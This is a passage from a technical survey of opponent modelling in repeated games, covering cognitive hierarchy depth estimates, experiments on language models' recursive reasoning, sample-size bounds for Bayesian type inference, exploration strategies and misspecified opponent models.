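| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy, deeper players have more accurate beliefs, and their guesses settle just above 22 instead of falling towards 0. The predicted population average is 33.5, a little below the average in Nagel's experiment. Camerer and colleagues fitted a τ of 1.1 to Nagel's data.

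Camerer and colleagues also estimated τ for 60 other games, including simple matrix games and games in which players decide whether to enter a market. The median estimate was 1.55, and the middle half lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The model fitted the choices substantially better than Nash equilibrium in all five sets of games. They suggest using τ = 1.5 to predict behaviour in new games.

Their model assumes that every player above level 0 works out the exact best response. They report that allowing for errors improved the fit only a little in most of their games. In later comparisons of many behavioural models, however, the Poisson version predicted less well than models in which higher-level players also make mistakes. A modeller that uses these levels should therefore give every move some probability, as ROTE does with its programs.

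### Whether one depth fits every game

An obvious objection to using a τ of 1.5 everywhere is that estimates vary widely, from 0 to 15.9 across the 60 games. In guessing games, τ was about 1 for a group of company chief executives and a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. Raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a person roughly doubled τ.

Some of the variation in these estimates is noise, since the confidence intervals typically span about one level and about half of those for the guessing games include 1.5. Some of the extreme values are also poor measures of depth. The three estimates of 0 came from games where many people chose the equilibrium move, which no number of levels would reach, so the model fit best when it treated everyone as choosing at random.

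The rules seem to matter even when the players are similar. Caltech students had a τ of 0.8 in a two-player guessing game and 1.8 in a three-player one. With two players, the lower number is always closer to two thirds of the average, so anyone at level 1 or above should pick 0. Many people didn't notice this, and their guesses can only count as random play in the model. The lower estimate probably reflects a failure to understand the game rather than a lack of thought about the other player.

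How much this variation matters depends on the payoffs. In the guessing game, levels 3 and 4 differ by about one point, so a small mistake about depth does little harm. In rock-paper-scissors, it can do much more. The table shows the whole population's first moves if level-0 players always open with rock and the higher levels follow the cognitive hierarchy. The three values of τ are all within or near the middle half of the estimates.

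| τ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Modeller's best move | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 63% | 0% | Paper | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 22% | 59% | 19% | Scissors | 0.36 |
| 2.2 | 29% | 24% | 46% | Rock | 0.22 |

The modeller therefore can't decide what to play in this game from an estimate made in other games, and still has to learn the opponent's level during the match. The estimate does suggest that very deep reasoning is unlikely, which helps the modeller choose where to stop the recursion.

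The choice of level 0 causes a similar problem. Earlier work had explained people's choices in hide-and-seek games with labelled hiding places by assuming that level-0 players favour labels that stand out. Wolff (2017) ran four experiments to measure which labels people notice. The original model failed to explain behaviour when any of these measurements was used as level 0. A modified version fitted the hide-and-seek data well but failed in a game where both players try to choose different labels. A good fit in one game may therefore come from a convenient choice of level 0 rather than the right depth of reasoning.

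### Depth in competitive games

Goodie et al. (2012) found that when games were simple and competitive, people reasoned more deeply than earlier experiments had suggested. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 184 people play rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2, with 40 rounds against each. The players thought they were facing another person.

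Sohail and colleagues fitted several models to the moves. In the model that best fit people's moves, each player keeps updating a belief about the opponent's level and replies one level higher, up to that player's own limit. The estimated limit was level 3 for 80 of the 184 people, well above the average of 1.5 in one-shot games.

People could reason at level 3 but did not always use the right level. They clearly adapted to the level-0 program, only partly to level 1, and not to level 2. Their scores fell slightly as the programs became more sophisticated. These results depend on inferring beliefs from moves, and the analysis of adaptation left out almost half of the rounds because no belief was clearly dominant. Players also had only three seconds for each choice, which may have made deep reasoning difficult.

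A second experiment used the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. In the model that best described the 67 human employees, the employee anticipates how their choices will affect what the employer does next. This is deeper reasoning than fictitious play, which only tracks the employer's past choices.

Computer simulations test how much deeper reasoning helps. De Weerd et al. (2013, 2017) simulated games between agents that reasoned to different depths. The first two levels of reasoning about the other agent helped, but further levels added little. This makes sense if few opponents reason deeply enough for the extra levels to matter. In the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, only about 7% of players are above level 3, and a player that goes from level 4 to level 5 changes its guess by less than half a point.

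### Language models and long chains of reasoning

Depths of reasoning estimated from people may not apply when an opponent is a language model, or when a program uses one to predict its opponents. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, GPT-5 outscored people against programs at all three levels and adapted to each. Its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated. DeepSeek's scores fell sharply, though less so when it was prompted to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own. The comparison with people was not entirely fair because each person faced all three programs in turn and had to notice the changes, whereas each run of a language model faced only one.

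To measure an opponent's depth of reasoning precisely, researchers need games in which players at each level act differently. Many standard games lack this property. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, give the example of two players who each claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims conflict. The best response to any claim is to take everything that is left. If a level-0 player claims some bundle, a level-1 player claims the rest and a level-2 player claims the original bundle, so an observer can't tell level 0 from level 2.

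Zhang and Sarkar built four games that avoid this problem for about ten levels. In one of them, two players each request between 50 and 70 points and receive what they request. A player gets 24 extra points for requesting exactly 2 less than the other player, or 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. Level 0 requests 70, level 1 68, level 2 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10. A model could get these answers by repeatedly subtracting 2 without thinking about the opponent, so another game has five players in a ring and answers that follow an irregular sequence, starting 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15.

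Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro were tested in two ways. In the first, the prompt described the opponent's reasoning level, from 0 to 9, and the model had to play one level higher. In the second, the model was given 30 of the opponent's past moves, with some random variation, and had to infer the level. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct moves. The second column for each game shows results against the most consistent opponents.

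| Model | Request game, level given | Request game, level inferred | Ring game, level given | Ring game, level inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 49 | 81 | 41 | 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 | 91 | 86 | 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 | 90 | 71 | 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 | 81 | 87 | 55 |

When they knew the opponent's level, three of the models could usually follow the recursion to depths that few people reach. After level 4, Sonnet 4.6 tended to stop one level short, although its individual best responses were usually right.

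Inferring the level was much harder in the other two games. In an auction where both bidders pay, accuracy fell from 54–93% to 10–18%. In a bargaining game, it fell from 49–88% to less than 3%. Being able to reason recursively is therefore little help if the modeller can't tell how deeply the opponent reasons.

Each model was more accurate when its written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected it to do. For Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 40% with such reasoning and 19% without. The reasoning may not have caused the difference, because the models may have written it more often in easier cases. Sonnet 4.6 also wrote it least often, in 6% of trials, yet judging by these figures, it had the highest accuracy overall.

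### Better play without better prediction

A high score doesn't show that a player has a good opponent model. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this with a hide-and-seek game in which each player chooses between two places. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse. Each match lasted 50 rounds. Of the six opponents, three used simple rules, such as repeating a choice after a win, and three reasoned recursively. The lowest-level recursive opponent learned how often the other player chose each place, and the higher-level ones modelled lower-level learners.

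Because the opponents were programs, Xie and colleagues knew the exact probability of each opponent's next move and, for the recursive ones, what it believed about the language model. This let them separately measure the language model's payoff, its predictions of the opponent's moves and its reports of the opponent's beliefs. They scored predictions by mean squared error, the average squared difference from the true probability, so lower is better. A simple baseline is to answer 0.5 every time.

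Training Qwen2.5-7B on good moves from past games improved its results against the most sophisticated opponent. Its average result as seeker went from a loss of 13.5 points a match to a gain of 2.3, and its average loss as hider shrank from 14.4 points to 1.2. A version trained to state a prediction before moving also played better in both roles. But when Xie and colleagues tested that version on recorded games, its error in predicting moves was 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a baseline that always answered 0.5. It also did worse than the baseline at reporting the opponent's beliefs.

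A player can predict inaccurately and still choose the best move, because that move depends only on which place is more likely. If the true probability is 0.55, a prediction of 0.95 leads to the same choice but has a squared error of 0.16, while a prediction of 0.5 has an error of only 0.0025. A player can also learn which moves tend to succeed without predicting the opponent.

Xie and colleagues then trained the same model directly on the opponents' move probabilities. The error fell from 0.081 to 0.010 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings. In a later test, removing this information from the prompt raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Leaving the information out of half of the training examples reduced the error on prompts without it from 0.049 to 0.034, but the improvement varied between opponents.

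GPT-5.4, a larger model, had a similar weakness. When given the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the move probabilities almost perfectly in 96% of cases. Without the rules, its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an error of 0.027, about twice the baseline of 0.013. Asking it to report those beliefs first did not reliably improve its predictions of the opponent's moves. It seems to have trouble working out what the opponent believes rather than using that information. When Xie and colleagues supplied the correct beliefs, the share of decisions in which it chose the best move rose from 67% to 96%, a large difference, though the comparison used only 54 decisions from six recorded games.

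### Recursion or extrapolation

A language model that predicts well from a history of play may be reasoning about the other players or just continuing a pattern. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tried to distinguish the two using a game with 50 players, all run by the same language model. In each of six rounds, the players see a cost and decide whether to join a project. Joining is more worthwhile when more of the others do, so each player has to predict what the rest will do.

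In equilibrium, the number of players who join depends only on the current cost. Liu and colleagues therefore used the same six costs in different orders. A player that reasons its way to the equilibrium should do equally well in any order, while one that extrapolates should do better when costs rise or fall steadily.

In the main results, which are for GPT-5, a steady trend helped. When the players depended only weakly on one another, seeing three past rounds reduced the typical distance from equilibrium from 6.2 players to 0.8 with steadily rising costs, and from 15.9 to 7.3 with costs that jumped up and down. When the players depended more strongly on one another, the distance fell from 11.1 to 5.6 with steadily rising costs and from 18.7 to 14.2 with jumping costs. Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's behaviour looks more like extrapolation than recursive reasoning.

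The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. In another jumping order, seeing past rounds reduced the distance from 17.2 to 3.3, so history can help a lot even without a steady trend. The distances also differed greatly between orders when players saw no history, although the order should not matter then. Finally, the equilibrium is the right choice only if the others play it. If they don't, a good modeller should use past rounds to predict how many will join.

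Newer models play simple games of hidden information very well, but it is less clear that they do so by modelling their opponents. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of twelve language models in 50 computer-generated betting games. Three were added in September 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, though its lead over the next three models was within the margin of error. In the games that the researchers could solve, at least 99% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were best responses to equilibrium play.

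They also scored the models' written reasoning. More reasoning about private cards correlated with higher winnings in games where those cards mattered most, and the same was true of planning ahead. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such correlation. But each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier ones, so they had little chance to learn about an opponent.

A separate test with earlier models measured how much that knowledge could help. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B won about 0.7 more chips a game when they could read the program their opponent was following than when it was hidden. In five games with exact solutions, Shadarevian and colleagues scored play from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best. Seeing the program raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.81 to about 1 and Sonnet 4.6's from 0.71 to about 1. Llama 3.3 70B, the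 weakest of the three, stayed at 0.53, so it had trouble using even a perfect model of its opponent.

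## How much play each method needs

A modeller that can read its opponent's program, as GPT-5.4 could in that last test, doesn't need to see any moves. Most modellers have to learn from play, and the match may end before they have seen enough. How much play they need depends mainly on what they know before the match starts.

### Estimating probabilities by counting

Suppose the opponent chooses among k actions with fixed probabilities, and the modeller estimates each probability by its frequency over n rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the chance that a given frequency is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Adding this up over the k actions gives the number of rounds after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate is off by more than ε:

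n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

In rock-paper-scissors, limiting the error to at most 0.1 with 95% confidence takes ln(120)/0.02, or 240 rounds. Halving the error would take four times as many.

If the opponent's move may depend on earlier rounds, the modeller needs a sample of this size in every context.

| Past rounds used | Contexts | Rounds for 95% confidence in each context | Rounds for 95% confidence in all contexts at once |
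|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 240 | 240 |
| 1 | 9 | 2,160 | 3,150 |
| 2 | 81 | 19,440 | 37,260 |

The last column is stricter because a 5% chance of failure in each of 81 contexts could mean about four bad estimates. Both columns assume that all contexts come up equally often, which they rarely do. Against the rock-leaning player, a modeller that mixes evenly sees some of the nine contexts only once in 12 rounds, so observing one of these 240 times takes about 2,880 rounds. A modeller that always plays paper never sees six of the nine.

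Choosing the right reply takes much less data than estimating the probabilities. Paper is the best reply whenever the opponent plays rock more than a third of the time and scissors less than a third. After about 75 rounds against the rock-leaning player, the counts favour paper about 95% of the time. Against the copier, the modeller needs only 24 rounds to collect eight observations after each of its three moves, and these give the right reply to a given move 96% of the time. But this requires knowing that only the modeller's own last move matters. If the modeller keeps separate counts for all 81 two-round contexts, collecting eight observations of each takes 648 rounds.

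This is why methods such as CMLeS look for the shortest context that predicts well. Like the bound above, the payoff guarantee that Chakraborty and Stone prove for CMLeS holds only with high probability.

### Telling types apart

With a list of types, the modeller doesn't have to estimate any probabilities. It only has to find out which type fits. After each move, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two types by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to that move, so the logarithm of the odds changes by the logarithm of that ratio. If the opponent is really type 1, the average change per round is

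D = Σ_b π₁(b) × ln(π₁(b) / π₂(b)),

where π₁(b) and π₂(b) are the probabilities of move b under the two types. This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the types make the same prediction and positive otherwise.

Against a rock-leaning player, each rock multiplies the odds of "rock-leaning" over "uniform" by 1.5, and each other move multiplies them by 0.75. The average gain is

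1/2 × ln 1.5 + 1/2 × ln 0.75 = 0.059 nats a round.

Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to ln 100, or 4.6 nats. If the two types start out equally likely, reaching those odds takes about 78 rounds on average. After 78 rounds, about 7% of rock-leaning players will still, by chance, look more like uniform ones.

Against this opponent, type-based reasoning has no real advantage over counting, which usually finds the right reply in about 75 rounds. It does have an advantage when the opponent's moves depend on the history. A copier differs from a uniform player by 0.46 nats a round, so telling them apart at odds of 100 to 1 takes about ten rounds. Identifying a player who copies the modeller's move from two rounds ago takes just as long, provided that player is on the list, whereas a modeller that counts would need observations in 81 contexts.

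A longer list of types requires only a little more play. Doubling the number of equally likely types adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the evidence needed. That is about 12 more rounds if the types are as hard to tell apart as the rock-leaning and uniform players, and one or two if they differ as much as the copier and the uniform player. HBA's three to five rounds in the study of priors are therefore plausible for types that often choose different actions.

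*On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) proves that the product posterior eventually predicts correctly, but the theorem doesn't give the number of rounds this takes. The divergence does give a rate, though only for situations that come up in play.

### Data before the match, or assumptions instead

Classification needs about as much data as counting, but most of it comes from earlier games. Consider the rule that labels an opponent a copier if it has repeated at least 12 of the last 20 moves. The designer has to choose the 12, and could test all 21 thresholds from 0 to 20 on labelled recordings. To be 95% confident that every threshold's measured accuracy is within five percentage points of its true accuracy, the bound requires

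ln(2 × 21/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) = 1,347 recorded matches.

At 20 rounds each, that is almost 27,000 rounds, more than the 19,440 for counting in 81 contexts. Fewer would be enough in practice, because copiers and rock-leaning players are so different. The designer also collects the recordings only once. Over 1,000 later opponents, they average about 27 rounds per opponent, and each new match still needs only 20 rounds of observation. The method therefore suits a game with a large archive, such as StarCraft, but not a game that nobody has played before.

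Recursive reasoning needs no data to predict an opening move, because it starts from assumptions about the opponent's payoffs, its rationality and the behaviour of level 0. If those are right, the modeller only has to learn the opponent's level. Suppose a player makes the move its level calls for 80% of the time and each of the other moves 10% of the time. When two levels call for different moves, each round gives an average of 1.46 nats of evidence for the true one, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes just over three rounds. Levels 0 and 3 open with the same move, so the opening round can't distinguish them. If the modeller also has to infer the opponent's payoffs from its moves, the method loses much of its advantage in needing little data.

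### Situations that never come up

All these figures apply only if the modeller sees the relevant behaviour. Some behaviour appears only if the modeller provokes it, and a longer match doesn't help if the modeller never does.

An opponent with few internal states can still take many rounds to learn. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player might play rock until the modeller makes one particular sequence of ten moves, and paper from then on. Any wrong move sends the modeller back to the start of the sequence. An automaton with 11 states can play this way, but there are 59,049 possible sequences, and a modeller choosing moves at random would take about 89,000 rounds on average to find the right one. Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein point out in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* that learning a fixed automaton can take exponential time, and they identify a simpler class that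 a modeller can learn in polynomial time.

Finding the sequence takes a long time, but a wrong guess does no lasting harm. The trigger player in the prisoner's dilemma is more dangerous, because it defects forever once the modeller defects. Suppose both players have cooperated for 1,000 rounds. The opponent could be a trigger player or one that always cooperates. Both types would have made the same moves, so the odds between them have not changed. Counting doesn't help either, because the modeller has no observations of what the opponent does after a defection.

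The modeller can find out the opponent's type only by defecting. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the modeller's prior. With ten rounds left, a modeller that avoids the risk can cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, when the opponent has no time to punish it. That earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points against either type. A modeller that defects from now on earns 50 against an opponent who always cooperates and 14 against a trigger player. The gain and loss are both 18, so defecting from now on is better only if the modeller thinks the opponent is more than 50% likely to be the type that always cooperates. The threshold is the same with 100 rounds left, because the gain and loss grow by the same amount.

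The calculation changes if the modeller will meet many opponents who all use the same strategy. An irreversible mistake is then much less serious, because each match starts afresh. The test loses at most 18 points, in the first match only, but if the opponents are the harmless type, it gains 18 points in every match. Over 100 matches, testing raises the expected total score if the chance of the harmless type is above 1 in 101.

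### Lookahead exploration

Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, inferred an opponent's automaton from whatever moves occurred in play, which meant guessing any transitions those moves had not tested. *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1997) added deliberate exploration. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, exploration significantly improved the results of a modeller that already learned automata.

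The modeller still had to choose which experiments to run. An agent that defects at random in 5% of rounds has a 40% chance of setting off a trigger player within ten rounds, whether or not it needs the information. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) instead proposed lookahead-based exploration, which they described more fully in 1999. The modeller keeps a "mixed model", a probability distribution over several automata that fit the opponent's past behaviour. It values each action by its long-run contribution to both payoff and knowledge of the opponent. HBA's planning follows the same principle.

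In a small example of the calculation, the opponent is one of three automata, ten rounds remain, and both players have cooperated so far. The modeller considers defecting once and then cooperating, as in the earlier test for tit-for-tat. If the opponent retaliates, the modeller would cooperate once more to see whether the opponent forgives. The modeller would then play the best reply to whichever automaton has not been ruled out.

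| Opponent | No test | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 32 | 48 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 31 |
| Trigger player | 32 | 12 |

With probabilities of 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15 for the three opponents, the test earns 32.4 on average and is only just worth running. If the trigger player's probability rises from 0.15 to 0.20 and the second opponent's falls to 0.55, the average drops to 31.45 and the test is no longer worth running. The modeller could not learn from cooperative play, however long it lasted, which set of probabilities is closer to the truth.

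Carmel and Markovitch report that lookahead did better than other exploration methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. That game suits the method well, since a bad experiment can do so much damage there. The calculation protects the modeller only from dangers that appear in its mixed model. If that model omits the trigger player from the example above, the test looks well worth trying. Albrecht and Stone still list safe and efficient exploration among the field's open problems.

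### The value of information

A modeller that explores an unpromising action gives up the payoff of a better one, even when nothing irreversible happens. *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999) weighs this loss against the value of information, which is the expected improvement in later decisions, for a single agent learning about its environment. *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2003) extends the idea to settings where the agent must also learn about other players.

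Their agent keeps beliefs about the rules and rewards of the game, beliefs about the other players' strategies, the current state, and as much of the history as those strategies require. Call all of this b. The value of an action a is

Q(a, b) = E[r + γ × V(b′)], with V(b′) = max_a′ Q(a′, b′).

Here r is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor, and b′ is what the agent will believe after seeing the result. The expectation is over the other players' actions, the next state and the reward. Since b′ includes what the agent has learned, the formula needs no separate bonus for exploring.

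Solving these equations exactly is usually impossible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations. One looks a single step ahead. The other samples several possible versions of the game and asks how much the agent would gain by learning the true value q of an action:

- If the action currently looks best, but q is below the estimate for the second-best action, the gain is the difference between the two.
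- If another action currently looks best, but q is above that action's estimate, the gain is again the difference.
- Otherwise the agent would not change its choice, so the gain is zero.

The agent averages the gain over the samples, adds it to the action's estimated value and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a safe action is known to be worth 2, and a risky one is worth 10 in one of five samples and −1 in the other four. The risky action has an average value of 1.2. Learning its true value would gain 8 in one sample out of five, or 1.6 on average, so its total is 2.8 and the agent tries it. If the bad outcome is −20 instead of −1, the average value falls to −14 while the value of information stays at 1.6, so the agent takes the safe action.

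They tested this on a game in which two partners always receive the same payoff:

| | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **a1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **a2** | k | 0 | 10 |

The partners do best by coordinating on one of the two outcomes worth 10, but if they aim for different ones, they receive a negative payoff, k. With k = −20, a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to choose any move expects an average payoff of −3.3 from a0 and 0.67 from a1.

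Three existing methods explored optimistically to reach an outcome worth 10. With k = −20, they reached one in almost all of their 30 runs, but they incurred so many penalties on the way that both Bayesian methods earned significantly more total discounted reward. With γ = 0.95, the sampling method settled on an outcome worth 10 in 25 runs and the one-step method in 14. With γ = 0.75, however, the general-purpose learning algorithm WoLF-PHC earned more than the sampling method and reached an outcome worth 10 in every run.

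With a penalty of k = −100, the Bayesian agents that started with good information about the rewards settled for the outcome worth 2 in 22 and 23 of 30 runs. This caution had some justification, because with γ = 0.95, earning 8 extra points in every future round is worth 160 now, and two penalties would wipe out that gain. These agents still earned much more than the four other methods.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier acknowledge that a poor prior or an unlucky early sample can permanently mislead such an agent. They accept this risk because an agent that insisted on finding the best outcome would have to take drastic losses.

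The experiments provide limited evidence about probing an opponent's strategy. The sampled games differed in their rules and rewards, while the agents modelled each other with simple counts, as in fictitious play. An agent with such a model would expect a trigger player to keep cooperating after a defection. The general equations allow for strategies that react to the history, but the modeller still has to include them in the prior.

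### Steering the opponent to a revealing choice

A modeller can sometimes learn faster without scoring less. Suppose the opponent is the copier, but the modeller knows only that it is either the copier or the rock-leaning player. After the modeller plays rock, both types favour rock, and the opponent's next move provides 0.19 nats of evidence on average. After paper or scissors, the types favour different moves, and the average is 0.68 nats. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 therefore takes about 24 rounds if the modeller keeps playing rock, but only seven if it keeps playing paper. Paper is also the best reply to the rock-leaning player, and repeating it breaks even against the copier.

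*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* applies this idea to physical tasks. The robot has a list of goals the person might have and a set of possible strategies for each. In each situation, it averages the strategies for each goal to get one prediction per goal, then adds up the differences between every pair of predictions. A situation is a "critical decision point" if the total exceeds a threshold. Measured by the sum of absolute differences, the predictions for the copier and the rock-leaning player differ by 0.6 after rock and 1.1 after paper.

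The robot looks several moves ahead, alternating its own options with the person's likely replies. It scores each possible sequence by how well it serves the task and how revealing the person's next move would be. It makes the first move of the best sequence, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans again.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. Early on, the robot preferred actions that many recipes share. For example, if the meal could be oatmeal or a parfait, it fetched a spoon, which both require. That left the person to fetch salt for oatmeal or sugar for a parfait. A recipe took 18.7 steps on average. The table shows how many extra steps each method added.

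| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Steering towards critical decision points | 0.70 |
| Maximising information gain | 7.02 |
| Steering without regard to past actions | 9.46 |
| Updating beliefs without steering | 11.0 |

The poor result for maximising information gain shows that probing can hurt performance in cooperative tasks too. The robot using this method often took specific actions to test a guess, such as fetching an onion when the dish turned out to be a smoothie. Actions shared by the possible dishes reveal less immediately but are useful whichever guess is right.

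Another test of the method used hide-and-seek, where the hider would rather not reveal anything. The hider follows a planned route, turns away when it sees the seeker and returns to its route once the seeker is out of sight. The seeker shows itself to push the hider towards a place where the possible routes diverge, then withdraws and watches which way the hider goes. With real robots, this seeker caught the hider in 27 steps on average. A seeker that always closed in took about 51, because it kept triggering evasive moves unrelated to the planned route. One that explored at random took about 66.

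These tests favoured the robot. The "people" were either simulated or played by one of the researchers, who followed a strategy from the robot's list. The planner also assumes that people make no mistakes and never change their goals. The cooking robot needed 300,000 generated action sequences to train its goal predictor, so part of its speed came from data collected before the task began. In hide-and-seek, the seeker's trick worked because the hider always went back to its original route, whereas a person who noticed the herding could choose another.

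## When the opponent is outside the modelled set

In the robot experiments, the people being modelled followed strategies from the robot's own list. Real opponents may follow a strategy that isn't on the modeller's list, a problem called misspecification. More play doesn't necessarily help, because the modeller can become more and more certain of a wrong model.

### Certain and wrong

Suppose a modeller's list contains only the uniform player and the rock-leaning player, with equal probabilities, but its actual opponent is the copier. Paper is the best reply to the rock-leaning player and as good as any other move against the uniform player, so the modeller plays paper every time. The copier therefore plays paper in 80% of rounds, and rock and scissors in 10% each.

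Each time the copier plays paper or scissors, the odds of "uniform" over "rock-leaning" are multiplied by 4/3, and each time it plays rock, they are multiplied by 2/3. If the copier's moves match its probabilities exactly, the modeller is 90% sure of "uniform" after 10 rounds and 99% sure after 20. After 100 rounds, the odds in favour of "uniform" are about three billion to one. The modeller breaks even by playing paper and has no reason to try anything else, so it misses the 0.7 a round it could earn against the copier.

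A uniform player would produce 80 or more papers in 100 rounds less than once in 10¹⁹ matches. Bayes' rule still shifts probability toward that type, because it only compares the types on the list and the rock-leaning player makes that result even less likely. Albrecht and colleagues note that the posterior measures how likely the types are relative to one another, not whether any of them is true.

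The modeller's own moves can affect which wrong type the evidence favours. If the modeller kept playing rock, the copier would mostly play rock too, and the modeller would become certain that it faced a rock-leaning player. Once the modeller switched to paper in response, the evidence would start to favour the uniform player again.

### The closest type wins

Suppose the opponent's strategy is fixed and its moves are independent, with probability p(b) for each move b. Let D(p, π) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the opponent to a type π, the same measure that gave the speed of learning when the true type was on the list. After each round, the log odds of type 1 over type 2 change on average by

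Σ_b p(b) × ln(π₁(b) / π₂(b)) = D(p, π₂) − D(p, π₁).

This is positive if type 1 has the smaller divergence. Over many rounds, the posterior therefore concentrates on the type with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large. While the modeller plays only paper, the copier behaves like a fixed player with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Its divergence is 0.46 from the uniform player and 0.68 from the rock-leaning player, so the posterior concentrates on the uniform player.

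The closest type by this measure isn't always the most useful. Suppose the list contains the uniform player and a perfect copier, which always copies. A modeller that planned against the perfect copier would earn 0.7 a round from the real copier. But the first time the real copier fails to copy, the perfect copier's probability falls to zero under Bayes' rule, leaving only the uniform player.

Allowing for errors solves this problem if the assumed error rate is high enough. If the listed copier departs from its rule 5% of the time, its divergence from the real copier is 0.14, so it easily beats the uniform player. At 1%, the divergence is 0.43 and the listed copier wins narrowly, but at 0.5% it loses.

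### Why sampling strategies is not enough

Poker programs that sample strategies from a prior face the same problem, because the opponent's exact strategy will almost never be in the sample. Ganzfried calls a method consistent if its model approaches the strategy of any fixed opponent as play continues, whichever strategies the method sampled. He uses two examples from rock-paper-scissors to prove that the sampled Bayesian best response is not consistent.

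In the first case, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The three sampled strategies are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The modeller's prediction is always a weighted average of these, so the predicted probability of rock can never exceed 0.5.

One might hope that the method works when some weighted average of the samples equals the true strategy, or in geometric terms, when the truth lies in their convex hull. The second example shows that it may not. The opponent plays each move a third of the time, and the samples are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Their equal average is exactly the opponent's strategy. But in three rounds in which the opponent plays each move once, the samples' likelihoods are:

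- first sample: 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032
- second sample: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018
- third sample: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.030

These small differences compound, and the posterior probability of the first sample approaches 1. The odds favouring it over the third sample grow slowly, taking about 214 rounds on average to reach 100 to 1. The modeller ends up playing scissors and expects to gain 0.2 a round, but it breaks even.

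The method fails because Bayes' rule treats the samples as explanations of which only one can be right, so it identifies the single sample that fits best rather than the best-fitting mixture. With more samples, the best one will tend to be closer to the truth, but the method is practical only with a fairly small number.

### Estimating a strategy without a list

Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the one with the highest posterior probability. It describes a strategy by giving each sequence r of the opponent's actions a number y_r, the product of the probabilities of those actions. For a valid strategy, these numbers can't be negative, and the numbers for the actions available at each information set must add up to the number for the sequence leading to it.

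The method chooses the valid y that maximises

Σ_r (α_r − 1) × ln y_r + Σ_t ln(Σ_r q_r × y_r).

The first part comes from the prior and has a parameter α_r for each sequence r. The second part has one term for each hand t. The inner sum covers every sequence consistent with what the modeller saw, and q_r is the relative chance of the cards that go with sequence r. A hand that ends in a showdown leaves one possible sequence, while a fold usually leaves several.

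If every α_r is at least 1, this function is concave, so a search cannot get stuck at a local peak below the maximum. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small uphill step, then moves to the nearest valid strategy.

In the earlier example with three cards, the modeller bluffed 100 times with the jack and saw 50 calls with a king, 25 calls with a queen and 25 folds. Let k and u be the opponent's probabilities of calling with the king and the queen. With every α_r set to 1, the function to maximise is, apart from a constant,

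50 × ln k + 25 × ln u + 25 × ln((1 − k)/2 + (1 − u)/2).

The maximum is at k = 1 and u = 0.5, which is the opponent's true strategy, so the modeller did not need to list that strategy in advance.

Ganzfried proves that the estimate converges to the truth if the modeller keeps collecting observations that together identify the opponent's strategy. Reaching all of the opponent's information sets doesn't guarantee such observations. In Ganzfried and Sun's game, the modeller saw every bet but never a card, so no method could have learned which bets came from which card. Playing a best response to the current model doesn't guarantee them either, since it may avoid the situations that would correct the model.

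He tested the method in Kuhn poker, a game played with a king, a queen and a jack. Each player pays $1 and gets one card. The first player can bet $1 or check (pass without betting). After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can bet, and the first player must then call or fold. The modeller played first in 3,000-hand matches against 100 fixed opponents drawn from the prior. The sampling methods used ten samples. The table shows expected winnings in the last hand.

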